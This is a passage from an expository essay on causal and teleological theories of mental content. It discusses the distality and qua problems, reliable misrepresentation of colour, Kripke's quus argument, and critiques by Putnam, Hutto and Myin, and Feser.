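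She prefers the far end of the chain because information runs only one way along it. The retinal image carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the image, because the worm could be there with no toad looking. This gives the theorist a physical way to order the candidates, but it doesn't obviously explain why the representation should be about the farthest one.

Peter Schulte raised a different problem in 2018, with an imaginary insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The toad's visual system then has the function of responding to potassium by responding to redness. Potassium is more distal than redness, so on Neander's principle the toad's state means that something rich in potassium is there. Neander can't easily accept this, because she argued in the case of the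 frog that vision represents the visible features of prey and not its value as food.

### Constancy

Schulte's own solution relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a stable feature of an object while the stimulation from it changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies away, although its image on the retina shrinks. In an eye 16.9 millimetres deep, a horse 1.6 metres tall casts an image 1.35 millimetres high from 20 metres away and half as high from 40 metres. If the brain also has some measure of the distance, it can recover the horse's height:

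height of object = height of image × distance / depth of eye

Both images then give 1.6 metres. Several cues can indicate distance, including the difference between the two eyes' views when the object is near.

Schulte applies this to the T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain, which respond to small, elongated objects that move lengthwise, as worms do. In his example, an object one centimetre high activates the cells both when its image covers 2° of the visual field and when it covers 32°. From these angles, the object's distance works out to about 29 centimetres in the first case and less than 2 in the second.

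1. A perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to.
2. That function depends on what normally caused the state when the system was helping earlier toads to survive. A normal cause must have been present every time.
3. Earlier toads caught worms at many distances, so the images varied and no single type was present every time.
4. A worm-like object was present every time, so the state represents that.

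As with Dretske's retinal states, someone could suggest that the normal cause was "a 2° image nearby in one case, or a 32° image in another, or any of the sizes between". Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. He adds a third condition for the potassium case, where redness and potassium are equally natural. When two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one, which in this case is redness.

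Garson thinks Dretske's solution is better. Constancy lets many stimuli produce a single state, but so does having both eyes and ears, and Schulte's argument applies equally to both. Garson also finds Schulte's naturalness condition ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to get the right result. Garson denies that the potassium case concerns distality, because redness and potassium content are both properties of the insect. The case is therefore about which of the insect's properties the toad represents, not which link in the causal chain.

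Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, rejects these criticisms and argues against the Dretskean alternative. An animal with fixed wiring and only one sense can have size constancy, but it can't learn new signs of its prey. Dretske's argument would therefore leave the content of its perceptions unsettled, which is at least one reason to want a separate account of perception.

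### A constant in the image

The most serious objection to Schulte's view concerns how constancy works. The brain has contact with an object only through the senses, so if its response stays the same while the image changes, something about the image must have stayed the same too. Balthazar shows this with a simple model of how people see shades of grey. In the model, a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey one beside it reflects half.

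| | Light on white | Light on grey | Reaches eye from white | Reaches eye from grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Dim light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Uneven light | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

The white surface in dim light sends the eye as much light as the grey surface does in bright light. A visual system could still tell them apart if it treated the brightest region of the image as white and judged the other regions against it. This rule would produce constancy, because white would look white in both bright and dim light. It would also produce an illusion in the uneven light, where the system would take the grey surface for white.

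Whenever a white surface triggers the "white" state in this model, the image also has a region brighter than the rest, so by Schulte's second step that property of the image is a normal cause as well. If the state represented that property, there would be no illusion in the uneven light, because the grey surface really does produce the brightest region. Size may work similarly, since a horse beside a fence covers the same fraction of the fence's height in the image whether the two are near or far.

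Schulte could reply that the surface's colour is a more natural property than a comparison between parts of an image. Balthazar doubts this. Being brighter than the rest isn't a disjunctive property, and a surface's colour often depends on comparisons too, between energy levels. A pigment absorbs light only when a photon's energy matches the gap between an electron's present energy and a higher level that is free. The surface's overall tendency to reflect light may look simpler, but many different physical mechanisms can produce it, so it could count as disjunctive.

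This objection is strong against the simple model but probably weaker against real vision. A brain that combines shadows, edges, the views from two eyes and the colours of many surfaces responds to something in the image that nobody could describe briefly, whereas "a white surface" is still a short description of the cause outside. The argument then depends on whether simplicity is a fact about the world or about the describer. Roche and Sober measure simplicity by the Akaike Information Criterion, which Sober and colleagues also applied to the disjunction problem. A model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus the number of its adjustable parameters. In their example, a model on which flies cause a frog's neural state has one parameter and gives the data a probability of 10%. A model on which ten retinal states cause it has ten parameters and gives the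 data a probability of 90%. The scores are −3.3 and −10.1, so the fly model scores much higher. As with the disjunction problem, though, the score is evidence of what a state means and doesn't explain what makes it mean that.

### What an action needs

Another approach is to look at what follows the token. If there is a horse in the field, the horse-keeper can saddle it, even if she learned of it from an odd image or from no image at all. She can't do so if there is no horse, even if she has the right image. Her actions succeed because of the horse, and images matter only as a way of finding it. Millikan's theory directly implies that the token represents the horse, since it holds that a state represents the condition its user needs. According to Ryder, Millikan claims that teleosemantics can solve the distality problem only by giving up the idea that content is a kind of information.

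Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, explains representation in terms of both information and action. On his view, a nervous system builds a model of its body and surroundings, uses it to guide behaviour, and corrects it based on the results. He argues that this feedback is part of what makes a neural state represent a flower rather than the light from it.

However, feedback also reaches the brain through the senses. When the horse-keeper mounts, her brain receives signals of pressure and movement, and it could learn to predict those signals without representing anything beyond them. An explanation based on natural selection handles this problem better, because a toad can't live on images of worms, whatever signals its brain receives. For someone whose survival doesn't depend on horses, it is harder to say why success means getting a horse rather than the sensations of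 riding one.

### Tubas and brass instruments

A theory that picks out the right object must still explain which of the object's properties the token represents, because the token may carry information about several of them. If a token carries the information that a tuba is present, it also carries the information that a brass instrument is present, since every tuba is a brass instrument. Yet someone can recognise a tuba without knowing what a brass instrument is. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is why the person represents the thing as a tuba rather than as a brass instrument.

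The usual answer is nomic dependence, or dependence by a law of nature. Fodor requires a token to depend in this way on the property it represents. The token "tuba" depends on being a tuba rather than on being a brass instrument, because French horns and trombones don't trigger it. Dretske reached much the same result in 1981 by restricting a state's content to the most specific information it carries, which is also the information it is causally sensitive to.

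Balthazar sets out the version that Neander uses. An event causes a state because it has property D, and not because it has property Q, if it would still have caused the state with D but not Q, and would not have caused it with Q but not D. For example, a plastic tuba would trigger "tuba" and a brass trombone would not, so a brass tuba triggers "tuba" because it is a tuba, and not because it is brass.

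The same test can also pick out a thing's appearance instead of the thing itself. A strip of cardboard of the right shape and movement activates a toad's T5(2) cells, and food of the wrong shape doesn't, so by this test the cells respond to the shape and not to food or worms. A good plywood cut-out would trigger "horse" in someone looking from the gate, and a horse under a heap of blankets might not. The test then favours the content "thing that looks like a horse", which was true of the cow on the dark night. Fodor can answer that a person, unlike a toad, can find out about the horse under the blankets in other ways, so the token doesn't depend on any one look.

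Nomic dependence can also separate properties that only happen to occur together, as in Dretske's case of the plastic spheres. It fails when the properties can't occur separately. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, so nobody can ask how a brain would respond to a triangle with only one of these properties. Yet a pupil may believe that a triangle has equal sides and wonder whether its angles are equal. Silicone and polysiloxane are the same material under two names, but someone can have a belief about one and not the other.

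A causal theorist could say that the pupil's two thoughts have the same content, and that the pupil doesn't realise it. More often, theorists distinguish the thoughts by their effects inside the head. The thought of equal sides might lead the pupil to reach for a ruler, and the thought of equal angles to reach for a protractor. A physicalist can accept this, since a brain state's effects are as physical as its causes. Some theorists go further and distinguish broad content, which outside causes fix and which makes a belief true or false, from narrow content, which depends only on the state's role in the head. Ryder questions whether narrow content deserves to be called content, because it has so little to do with truth.

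## Thoughts whose objects cannot cause them

A child can think about a unicorn as easily as about a horse. But unicorns don't exist, so no causal chain runs from them to her thought, and a rule for picking out the right cause or link has nothing to apply to. Numbers, if they exist, don't cause anything either, and a thought about itself would have to be its own cause.

### Unicorns, Vulcan and Santa Claus

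One reply for things that don't exist is that laws of nature can hold even without instances. A salt crystal the size of a church would dissolve in water, although no such crystal has ever existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there could likewise be a law that unicorns cause "unicorn". If a white horse with a single horn walked up to the gate, the girl's brain would presumably token "unicorn". Fodor's theory could even explain a mistake about unicorns. An oryx seen from the side, with one long horn hiding the other, might also trigger the token, but only because it looks as a unicorn would.

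This reply doesn't cover Vulcan, a planet that some nineteenth-century astronomers believed to orbit between Mercury and the Sun. Laws connect properties, such as being a unicorn, but Vulcan would have been an individual. Even in the case of unicorns, the girl's brain would respond to a horned white horse only because of the pictures and stories she has met, so what those were about seems to matter more than the law does.

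Another reply is that the thought of a unicorn is complex. It combines representations of a horse, a horn and the relation of having, and each of these gets its content from real causes. This reply works well for Vulcan, since astronomers introduced the name for a planet that would explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. They had plenty of causal contact with planets and orbits, and their belief in Vulcan was false because nothing fitted the combined description.

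This reply works less well for Santa Claus. One child may know only that he brings presents, which is also true of her grandmother, while another may think he is a man who works in the shopping centre. Both are thinking about Santa Claus. Ryder notes that people can apparently think about a kind or an individual, even a mythical one, without knowing what distinguishes it from others. The reply also needs some simple representations whose causes clearly exist. The usual candidates include representations of colours, but some philosophers doubt that colours exist.

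The two children share a source. A causal theorist could trace each child's thought back through parents and books to the people who first told the story, much as Kripke traced the use of a name from speaker to speaker back to the naming of its bearer. This would explain how the children can think of the same figure but believe different things about him. However, the chain leads to storytellers, and the children aren't thinking about storytellers. Further back it reaches Saint Nicholas, a fourth-century bishop, but a child who believes that Santa lives at the North Pole doesn't have a false belief about a bishop. If the theorist said that the chain stops at the story, they would still have to explain what its first teller's thoughts were about, because a story already has content.

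Finally, the theorist can fall back on claiming that the causal conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, and leave thoughts about unicorns to another theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as ad hoc, since unicorns would be ordinary physical things if they existed. The girl may have learned about zebras and unicorns from the same picture book, and nothing in her brain indicates that her thoughts about one need a different theory from her thoughts about the other.

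### Numbers, negation and a thought about itself

Limiting the theory is more reasonable when the objects of thought are abstract. Addition has no location and reflects no light, so we shouldn't expect it to cause a mental plus sign. A theorist might account for a few small numbers by saying that groups of three things cause "three", but this wouldn't work for a trillion. Causal theorists generally concede such cases and leave them to another theory.

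The concession also affects ordinary beliefs about horses, because some of them contain negation. When the horse-keeper shines a torch on the cow and thinks "That is not a horse", horses may give "horse" its content. But the thought is true only because it contains "not", and the causal theory does not explain what "not" means.

According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Todd Buras argued in 2009 that some mental states are not about their causes, because some mental states are about themselves and nothing causes itself. For example, the thought "This thought is happening in brain tissue" is about itself, and it is true if physicalism is right.

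The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that leading causal theorists never claimed that every thought is about its cause. On their view, a whole thought gets its content from its parts and how they combine. "Brain tissue" could get its content from brains in the usual causal way. "This thought" seems to need its own rule, perhaps that it stands for whichever thought contains it. If thoughts are brain states, containment is a physical relation, so a physicalist can accept this rule. But containment isn't a causal relation, so Buras's argument does count against anyone who hopes to explain all content by causes.

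### Being wrong in the same way every time

A causal theorist can leave thoughts about unicorns and numbers for other theories to explain, but not the perception of colour, because perception is what a causal theory should explain best. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) asks what happens to the theory if nothing is coloured. She uses "tracking theories" to mean all theories that identify representation with a causal or statistical connection to the world, including Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's.

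Suppose that a ripe tomato reflects some wavelengths more than others but doesn't have the simple red quality it appears to have. Every experience of something as red is then false. The experiences are also regular, since the same reflectance triggers the same experience each day. Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation. She compares it to a college entrance exam that gives the same students much the same scores every time but doesn't measure their aptitude. The later version of her definition has three conditions:

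1. A representation R represents a property P.
2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, it is wrong.
3. It does this regularly in the presence of some type of circumstance.

Heaviness may be another example. A dictionary seems heavy in itself, but how hard it is to lift also depends on which planet it is on. If the feeling of heaviness represents weight as an intrinsic property, and nothing has that property, then the feeling is always wrong, though it still helps someone find the dictionary in a dark room.

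The limits of the senses and the brain's priors explain how a cow can trigger a state whose proper cause is a horse, a mistake that better light or a better prior would have prevented. They don't explain errors like seeing a tomato as red when nothing has ever been red. Better light wouldn't reveal that the tomato isn't red. The eyes may be distinguishing its surface from others perfectly well, unlike when two different mixtures of light look the same, and the brain may be expecting exactly the signals it gets. And no red thing in the past can have set the standard that the tomato fails to meet.

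Mendelovici argues that these experiences would count as true under the usual rules for choosing a content-determining cause. Some theories choose the cause that is present when a state helps its owner to flourish. But a consistent error can help as much as the truth. A driver who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park by looking for something red. If sugary things taste sweet and many poisons taste bitter, the difference helps to keep people alive even if nothing is really sweet or bitter. A certain reflectance is present when the experience of red proves useful, so on these theories the experience represents that reflectance and is correct.

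Teleosemantics gives the same answer if the experience helped our ancestors in the same way. It allows an error when the environment has changed, for example if tomatoes really were red long ago and have since lost their colour. But natural selection would then keep preserving the experience because it responds to reflectance, and in later generations reflectance would become its content. The error would be temporary, whereas people could presumably be wrong about colour for as long as they exist.

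Fodor's theory requires that if red things didn't cause "red", nothing else would. But if there are no red things, then red things don't cause "red", and reflectances still do. Fodor could appeal to a law without instances, as he could for unicorns, and say that reflectances cause "red" only because red things would. Mendelovici finds this needlessly complicated, since the link between reflectance and experience explains everything that happens. She also doubts that a brain adapted to reflectances would respond to colours in a world that had them. A 1990 version of the theory has a greater problem, because it also requires that the thing represented has actually caused some of the tokens, which rules out both colours and unicorns.

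She thinks the problem is that tracking theories tie truth to some other kind of success, such as being useful or having a robust cause. On these theories, a false state must have some further defect, as the horse-keeper's token did when it arose in the dark, but the experience of red could be false without one.

### Whether a theory of content can prove that colours exist

Mendelovici argues in this paper that a theory of content shouldn't rule out reliable misrepresentation, not that there are actual cases of it. One of her reasons is that such cases could explain behaviour. People recognise and sort things by how heavy they feel, but they may conclude that a dictionary that is hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. If the feeling is regular but false, its regularity explains why people recognise and sort things successfully, and the bad inference is due to its falsity.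 She grants that other explanations are possible. An obvious one is that someone who correctly felt the dictionary's weight on Earth could make the same mistake because they didn't know about gravity.

Her other reason is more troubling for causal theorists. If a tracking theory is right, anyone can argue as follows:

1. I have experiences of red.
2. Some of them occur in conditions of the kind that determine content. For example, they are useful.
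3. On a tracking theory, a state can't misrepresent in those conditions.
4. So some things are red.

This would settle an old dispute about colour without anyone examining the surface of a coloured object, such as a tomato. People who want to know whether Bigfoot exists look for footprints rather than checking whether their thoughts about Bigfoot are useful.

Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics allows a great deal of regular error. Cockroaches run when fine hairs at their rear detect fast-moving air, and like the rabbit, they have many false alarms. A toad raised in a laboratory may see only food pellets, and so be wrong every time it snaps. If flies died out, all toads might keep misrepresenting pellets as flies for centuries, until selection changed what the toads' internal state meant.

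The theory excludes only the case where a state represents one property while a different property explains why selection preserved the system that produces it. Artiga says that this exclusion just restates the theory, so it isn't an objection. He accepts the argument about red, but denies that its premises are easy to establish. What an experience of red represents depends on what explains its selection, which takes research to discover. If the experiences turned out never to have tracked anything, he would conclude that they aren't representations, and so aren't false.

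Artiga adds that scientists already reason from inborn representations to past facts. Some doubt that mammals have an inborn fear of spiders, because only about 0.1% of the 35,000 spider species are poisonous. In his view, this reasoning assumes that an inborn fear would require enough poisonous spiders in the past.

Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, replies that a consequence can be unacceptable no matter how directly it follows from a theory. She tightens her definition to exclude the cockroach, whose state is sometimes true. On spiders, she says the scientists assume that an inborn fear must have been useful, but not that it was accurate.

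Mendelovici thinks introspection can tell people that they represent red, but her argument doesn't depend on it. What people infer from a thing's colour, and what they say and do about it, is also evidence of what they represent. Causal theorists rely on such evidence when they insist that "horse" doesn't mean "horse or cow on a dark night". If they could ignore it, they could accept the disjunctive meaning and would have no disjunction problem to solve. Mendelovici also points out that if colour concepts had no content, nobody could believe that nothing is coloured, as people who deny the existence of colours do.

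This answer is convincing against the suggestion that experiences of colour represent nothing, but less so against a theorist who says that they represent reflectances. When the horse-keeper sees the cow's horns, she takes back her belief, which is good evidence that "horse" never covered cows. But people who learn about reflectance don't usually stop calling tomatoes red. Perhaps by "red" they only ever meant a lasting feature of surfaces that eyes can detect, in which case the experiences are true and the causal theory is right about what they represent. Mendelovici allows that each case needs its own investigation, and colour may not be the best case for her view.

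### The role of a state in inference

When a thought's object cannot cause it, a physicalist can appeal to what the state does inside the brain. On an inferential-role theory, a state's content depends on the inferences it takes part in, which are also causal processes. The theory is most plausible for logic. Suppose a brain combines a state with "there is a horse". The combination prevents the brain from also accepting "there is a horse", and together with "there is a horse or a cow" it leads to "there is a cow". That is a good reason to say that the state means "not", and it doesn't require the brain to have encountered negation in the world. "Unicorn" could similarly get its content from its links to "horse", "horn" and "story".

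The theory also allows for consistent error. If people's inferences treat red as a simple quality on the surfaces of things, and nothing has such a quality, then all their judgements that something is red are false. But this depends on which inferences determine a concept. If all of them do, two people who differ in any belief differ in every concept, and they never believe the same thing. Ryder reports that defenders of the theory require only similar roles, while critics doubt that anyone can say how similar they must be. Counting only the inferences that define a concept would avoid this problem, but few concepts outside logic seem to have definitions.

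A thought's role inside the head may also fail to determine what would make it true. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth make the same inferences about "water", but their thoughts concern different liquids. If the role is only an abstract pattern of causes, it could even occur in a set of water pipes. Some theorists therefore add causal links to the outside world, which raise the disjunction problem.

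People also make mistakes in inference, and the theory has to separate those from the inferences that give a state its content. Kripke showed how hard this is with an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 answers "5" to 57 + 65. She is wrong if she means plus by "+", since the answer is then 122, but right if she means quus. All her earlier sums fit both meanings, and her tendency to answer "5" is as much a part of the sign's role as her tendency to give the usual answers. She might be inclined to change her answer later, but as Ryder says, calling that a correction assumes that she meant plus.

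### A model with the structure of the world

The other addition revives the idea that thoughts resemble things, but in structure rather than appearance. An orrery is a clockwork model of the solar system. Its brass balls don't look much like planets, but the gears make them move in relation to one another as the planets do. To find where Venus will be in two months, someone can turn the model Earth to its position on that date and see where the model Venus ends up. On a structural-resemblance theory, the brain contains a model like this. A state represents horses because its relations to other states match the relations of horses to other things. Since matching doesn't require causation, the theory might extend to numbers. A series of states that each lead to the next has the same structure as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

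Such a model can be wrong in one place and right elsewhere, as when an orrery with one bad gear puts only Venus in the wrong position. Williams, whose account comes from predictive processing, argues that the brain can detect such errors itself, because failed predictions are evidence that the model matches the world poorly. He also sees an advantage for his account over theories that depend on outside causes, because the structure that gives the model its content also guides behaviour.

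However, a single structure can match too many things. The series of states that matches the numbers also matches the days since last Christmas or the posts along an endless fence. Even the faulty orrery perfectly matches some possible solar system, and it is inaccurate only if it is a model of ours. Ryder concludes that something other than matching must determine what a model represents. He and Colin McGinn have used biological function for this, so their accounts face the Swampman objection and the problem of the frog.

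Williams holds that a brain models only those parts of its surroundings that matter for keeping the animal's body in working order. This narrows the choice of target, but it makes content relative to the animal, so a horse and a horsefly in the same field may not represent any of the same things. Matching also comes in degrees, while a belief that there is a horse in the field is either true or false, so a theorist would have to say how poor the match must be before the belief counts as false.

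Resemblance theories also have trouble explaining consistent error. Colours as people experience them have a structure, in which orange lies between red and yellow. If this structure helps people because it roughly matches relations among reflectances, then a resemblance theory implies that it represents those relations. The experience of red would again be roughly accurate, even if nothing is red in the way it appears to be.

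## Whether physical causes can fix content at all

When a causal theory gives the wrong content in some case, its defenders usually add a condition or narrow the theory's scope. Some philosophers think this can never work, because of what meaning is or what causes are. Others think brain states don't have the exact contents these theories were meant to explain.

### Kripke on dispositions to make mistakes

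In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke argued against any theory on which people's dispositions determine what they mean. He used the example of quus, a function that matches addition only when both numbers are below 57. His target includes causal theories that say "horse" means horse because of what would trigger it.

1. If physical facts make it true that a woman means plus by "+", they are facts about how she has used the sign or how she is disposed to use it.
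2. She has done a finite number of sums, and they fit both plus and some operation like quus.
3. Her dispositions are finite too. Reading one digit a second, she would need 95 years to read a number with three billion digits, so she has no disposition to add two such numbers.
4. Some of her dispositions are dispositions to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, they fit an odd operation on which her answers are correct.
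5. Nobody can set the mistaken dispositions aside without first knowing what she means.
6. So no physical fact makes it true that she means plus.

Kripke also argued that meaning sets a norm. Someone who means addition by "+" should answer 122 to 57 + 65, whereas her disposition determines only what she will answer.

Steps 4 and 5 generalise the disjunction problem, since the horse-keeper is disposed to apply "horse" to some cows. Fodor replied to step 3 that scientific laws idealise in the same way. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space, and physicists can use it without knowing everything else that would be true of such molecules. A theorist could consider what the woman would answer with unlimited time and memory. But Kripke had pointed out that nobody knows what someone with a vastly enlarged brain would do. She might go mad, and a theorist who stipulates that she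 would keep adding correctly has already assumed that she means plus.

Looking at how she gets her answers is more promising. Adding column by column repeats the same steps however long the numbers are, while a brain that computed quus would also have to compare each number with 57. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, quotes a similar argument from Neander about "grue", which applies to things seen before 2040 if they are green and to things seen later if they are blue. A grue detector would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock to switch between them. An animal with no such clock can't detect grue, so its colour states don't represent grue.

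Kripke answered arguments about mechanisms by pointing out that machines break down. If the woman's brain lacks a part that compares numbers with 57, someone could say that it is a faulty quus machine. A teleosemanticist can reply that neither selection nor learning ever favoured such a part, so its absence isn't a fault. This answers the quus objection, but it relies on functions that may themselves be indeterminate. It also gives only a limited account of norms. Her brain is "supposed" to produce 122 in the way a heart is supposed to pump, which may not mean that she has a reason to say 122.

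### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

W. V. Quine described a related problem in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or rabbit stage (a brief slice of a rabbit's life), since all three are present whenever any one of them is.

Many contributors to the discussion under Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* regard this as the central difficulty. (Psychosemantics is the search for a naturalistic theory of mental content.) Frances Egan argues there that the physical relations these theories rely on connect a mental state not only to cows but also to cow stages and undetached cow parts. Nobody can test how the horse-keeper's brain would respond to a horse without undetached parts.

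Ryder replies that the most natural explanation of why selection favoured a visual system involves whole objects. Physicists likewise say that protons attract electrons, and nobody insists that undetached parts of protons might be doing the attracting. If no description of the world is more natural than any other, the problem isn't special to content. This seems a fair defence, although Weiskopf thinks that progress requires strong and arguably non-naturalistic assumptions about which properties can help fix content.

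Eric Thomson, another contributor, hopes neuroscience can help. People with simultanagnosia, a disorder that follows brain damage, see only one object at a time, which suggests that the visual system has its own way of dividing a scene into objects. An experimenter could check whether that system registers one thing or two when a person sees a rabbit. The result might show that the person doesn't see the rabbit as two halves. It would not distinguish a rabbit from a rabbit stage, since either would register as one thing. Josh Weisberg doubts that vision draws such fine distinctions.

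### Putnam on what counts as the cause

Putnam's Twin Earth example is among the best evidence that surroundings help to fix content, but he later rejected the idea that causation could explain content. One of his arguments was about how people pick out causes.

1. A causal theory says that a token represents its cause, or a certain kind of cause.
2. Every event depends on many conditions. The horse-keeper's token depends on the horse, but also on the sunlight, the clear air and her working retinas.
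3. Physics does not mark one of these as the cause and the rest as background.
4. People make that distinction according to their interests.
5. Interests have content.
6. So the theory relies on content to explain content.

In the early 1980s Putnam gave the example of a pressure cooker that explodes because its valve has stuck. A hole in its side would also have let the steam out, but nobody says the lack of a hole caused the explosion. Visitors from Venus might blame a forest fire on the oxygen in Earth's air, which people on Earth take for granted.

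A causal theorist can answer that step 1 is out of date, because statistical theories consider how much each condition changes a token's probability rather than what caused the token. If there is air in the field on every occasion, the probability of "horse" given air is the same as the probability of "horse", so air carries no information about the token. A horse raises the probability a good deal. Once someone has specified the range of situations to compare, the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

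Interests can still play a role when the theorist specifies the range of situations to consider. On a planet where air was often missing, air would make a difference too. Dretske allowed that the circumstances a theory takes as fixed depend partly on pragmatic matters, which is close to what Putnam claimed. Teleosemantics has a better answer, because it takes the relevant situations to be the ones in which selection or learning actually took place. This leaves the familiar dispute about the frog, which is over whether an animal's history picks out one cause or several that were equally important to its survival.

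### Whether covariation has anything to do with truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that causal theories fail to explain how a state can have any content at all, a question that comes before which content it has. They call this first question the hard problem of content.

1. A state with content can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate.
2. Causal theories start from covariation, the tendency of one thing to vary with another.
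3. Covariation is everywhere. Tree rings vary with the age of the tree, and the length of a shadow varies with the height of the sun.
4. Rings and shadows are neither true nor false.
5. So covariation is not content, and something else has to account for truth and falsity.

They argue that biological function doesn't supply what is missing, and that much of perception and action involves no content. On their view, content appears only with language and shared practices.

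Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, replies to the objection that "bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world". Dretske defined indication by conditional probability, so whether it occurs in nature is a matter of fact, whatever philosophers' intuitions about the word. Rupert thinks such a definition should be judged by whether it helps scientists explain intelligent behaviour. He admits that stipulation has limits, because a theorist who redefines "representation" too freely has changed the subject.

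Dretske also agreed with steps 3 and 4. In his theory, a state becomes a representation only when it acquires the function of indicating something. Hutto and Myin can object that hearts have functions too, and a heart that stops isn't false. But a heart's function isn't to indicate anything. If a state has the function of occurring only when there is a horse, and it occurs when there is only a cow, that is at least very like being false. Whether it counts as false may depend on what more someone takes the word to mean.

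Hutto and Myin's second objection is that even if such states had content, the content would have no effects. Dretske illustrated this worry with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Likewise, a "horse" token might make someone fetch a saddle because of its voltage alone.

Dretske's answer relies on his account of how learning connects such a token to saddles. The token is what he calls the triggering cause of the walk, and it works through its physical properties. But the state leads to saddles only because it indicated horses during learning. He calls that relation a structuring cause, and it also gives the state its content.

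Rupert adapts this into three conditions that a mental representation must meet. It must belong to a system whose organisation explains intelligent behaviour, it must help to guide behaviour towards the things it represents, and it must have that role because of processes such as learning from error. Tree rings meet none of these conditions, so a causal theory doesn't imply that trees have thoughts.

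Against causal theories, Artiga and Sebastián object that explaining why a state means horse rather than cow is different from explaining why it means anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that sufficient conditions explain both. If conditions A, B and C are sufficient for meaning horse, a state that meets them has a meaning because it meets them. This is correct if the conditions are sufficient, but Hutto and Myin deny that they are.

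Jason Bridges argued in 2006 that causal theories contradict themselves. On such a theory, having the content "horse" consists in being reliably caused by horses. But when one thing consists in another, no mechanism connects them. No process gives gold its atomic number of 79, for example, because being gold is having that number. Yet causal theorists say that eyes and nerves are the mechanism by which horses cause "horse". Rupert replied in 2008 that scientists don't appeal to what things consist in, so a naturalist needn't either. A simpler answer is that the eyes and nerves are the mechanism by which horses cause a certain pattern of firing. The theory then explains why a pattern that horses cause in this way means "horse", and that explanation needs no mechanism.

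### Content that comes from experience

Phenomenal intentionality is content that a mental state is said to have because of what it is like to be in that state. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that much mental content is of this kind. There is something it is like to see a red apple. They think there is also something it is like to believe that there are more than ten Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two), and something different it is like to hope to discover a new one.

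Suppose two people have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives, but may differ in every other way. One of them may even be under a lifelong illusion. When one seems to see a red apple, so does the other, so their experiences present the world in the same way. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the two share some content, and that experience alone provides it. They then argue that experience depends only on what is inside a person. Light from an apple may trigger an experience without being part of it.

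1. Experience alone constitutes some content.
2. Only factors inside a person constitute experience.
3. So only factors inside a person constitute some content.

This is compatible with physicalism, since the inner factors could all be brain states. It conflicts with any theory on which all content requires a causal connection to the outside world. It is compatible with a theory that offers only sufficient conditions, but such a theory wouldn't apply to this content.

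Dretske and Michael Tye reject the second premise. They think that an experience has its character because of what it represents, and that outside factors fix what it represents. An experience of red feels the way it does because it represents red, and it represents red because of how the visual system is connected to red things. On this view, two people with identical brains could have different experiences if their brains had different histories. The reply is consistent, but it suggests that Swampman, who has no history, either has no experiences or needs a special explanation.

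The first premise is also open to doubt, at least for thoughts like the horse-keeper's. On the dark night, her experience might present a large animal with a certain outline, and this content was true because such an animal was there. To explain her mistake, a defender of phenomenal intentionality has to say that there is something it is like to think of a horse, as opposed to thinking of a horse or a cow in the dark. Some do, and cite the failure of causal theories to explain exact content as a reason to believe it. But people reach different answers when they introspect, and Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth seem to share all their experiences while thinking of different liquids.

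### Feser on a world in which causes have aims

Edward Feser thinks the whole difficulty comes from a mistaken idea of matter. He writes in the tradition of Aristotle and the medieval Scholastics, who held that purposes exist throughout nature. They argued that if A regularly produces B, A must in itself be directed towards producing B. They also held that whatever is in an effect must in some way be in its cause, so effects point back to their causes as well. Galileo, Descartes, Hobbes and Boyle removed this directedness from their picture of the physical world. Materialists inherited that picture, which Feser thinks is why they struggle to see how a brain state could be directed at anything.

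Feser makes his case by criticizing Dretske's 1986 paper, in which Dretske said that expanding metal naturally means that the temperature is rising. Feser asks to whom it means this, and whether it was a sign of anything before there were people to interpret it. He thinks that on a materialist's conception of matter, there is only expansion that follows heating, and the meaning comes from observers. He also doubts that a creature's ability to learn new signs gives its internal state a definite meaning, because he finds nothing in the physical facts that would keep the meaning stable as the creature learned.

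Feser therefore argues that materialists can't use "meaning", "function" and "information" to explain how thoughts are about things if the words are only figures of speech. If they mean the words literally, he argues, they must accept the Aristotelian view that nature contains directedness.

A naturalist can refuse to choose between the figurative and everyday senses of "information" and "function" by using them as technical terms. Dretske defines information in terms of probability, and the selected-effects account defines functions in terms of history. Feser could fairly reply that nothing defined this way points at anything, which would return the discussion to the dispute with Hutto and Myin. But his own view also has to explain error. If every effect points back to its cause, a "horse" token caused by a cow points back to the cow. An Aristotelian would need to add that the mind aims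 at knowing what things are, and that the token failed in that aim. This would explain the error by treating purposes in nature as basic, whereas teleosemantics tries to explain them.

### Content as a gloss

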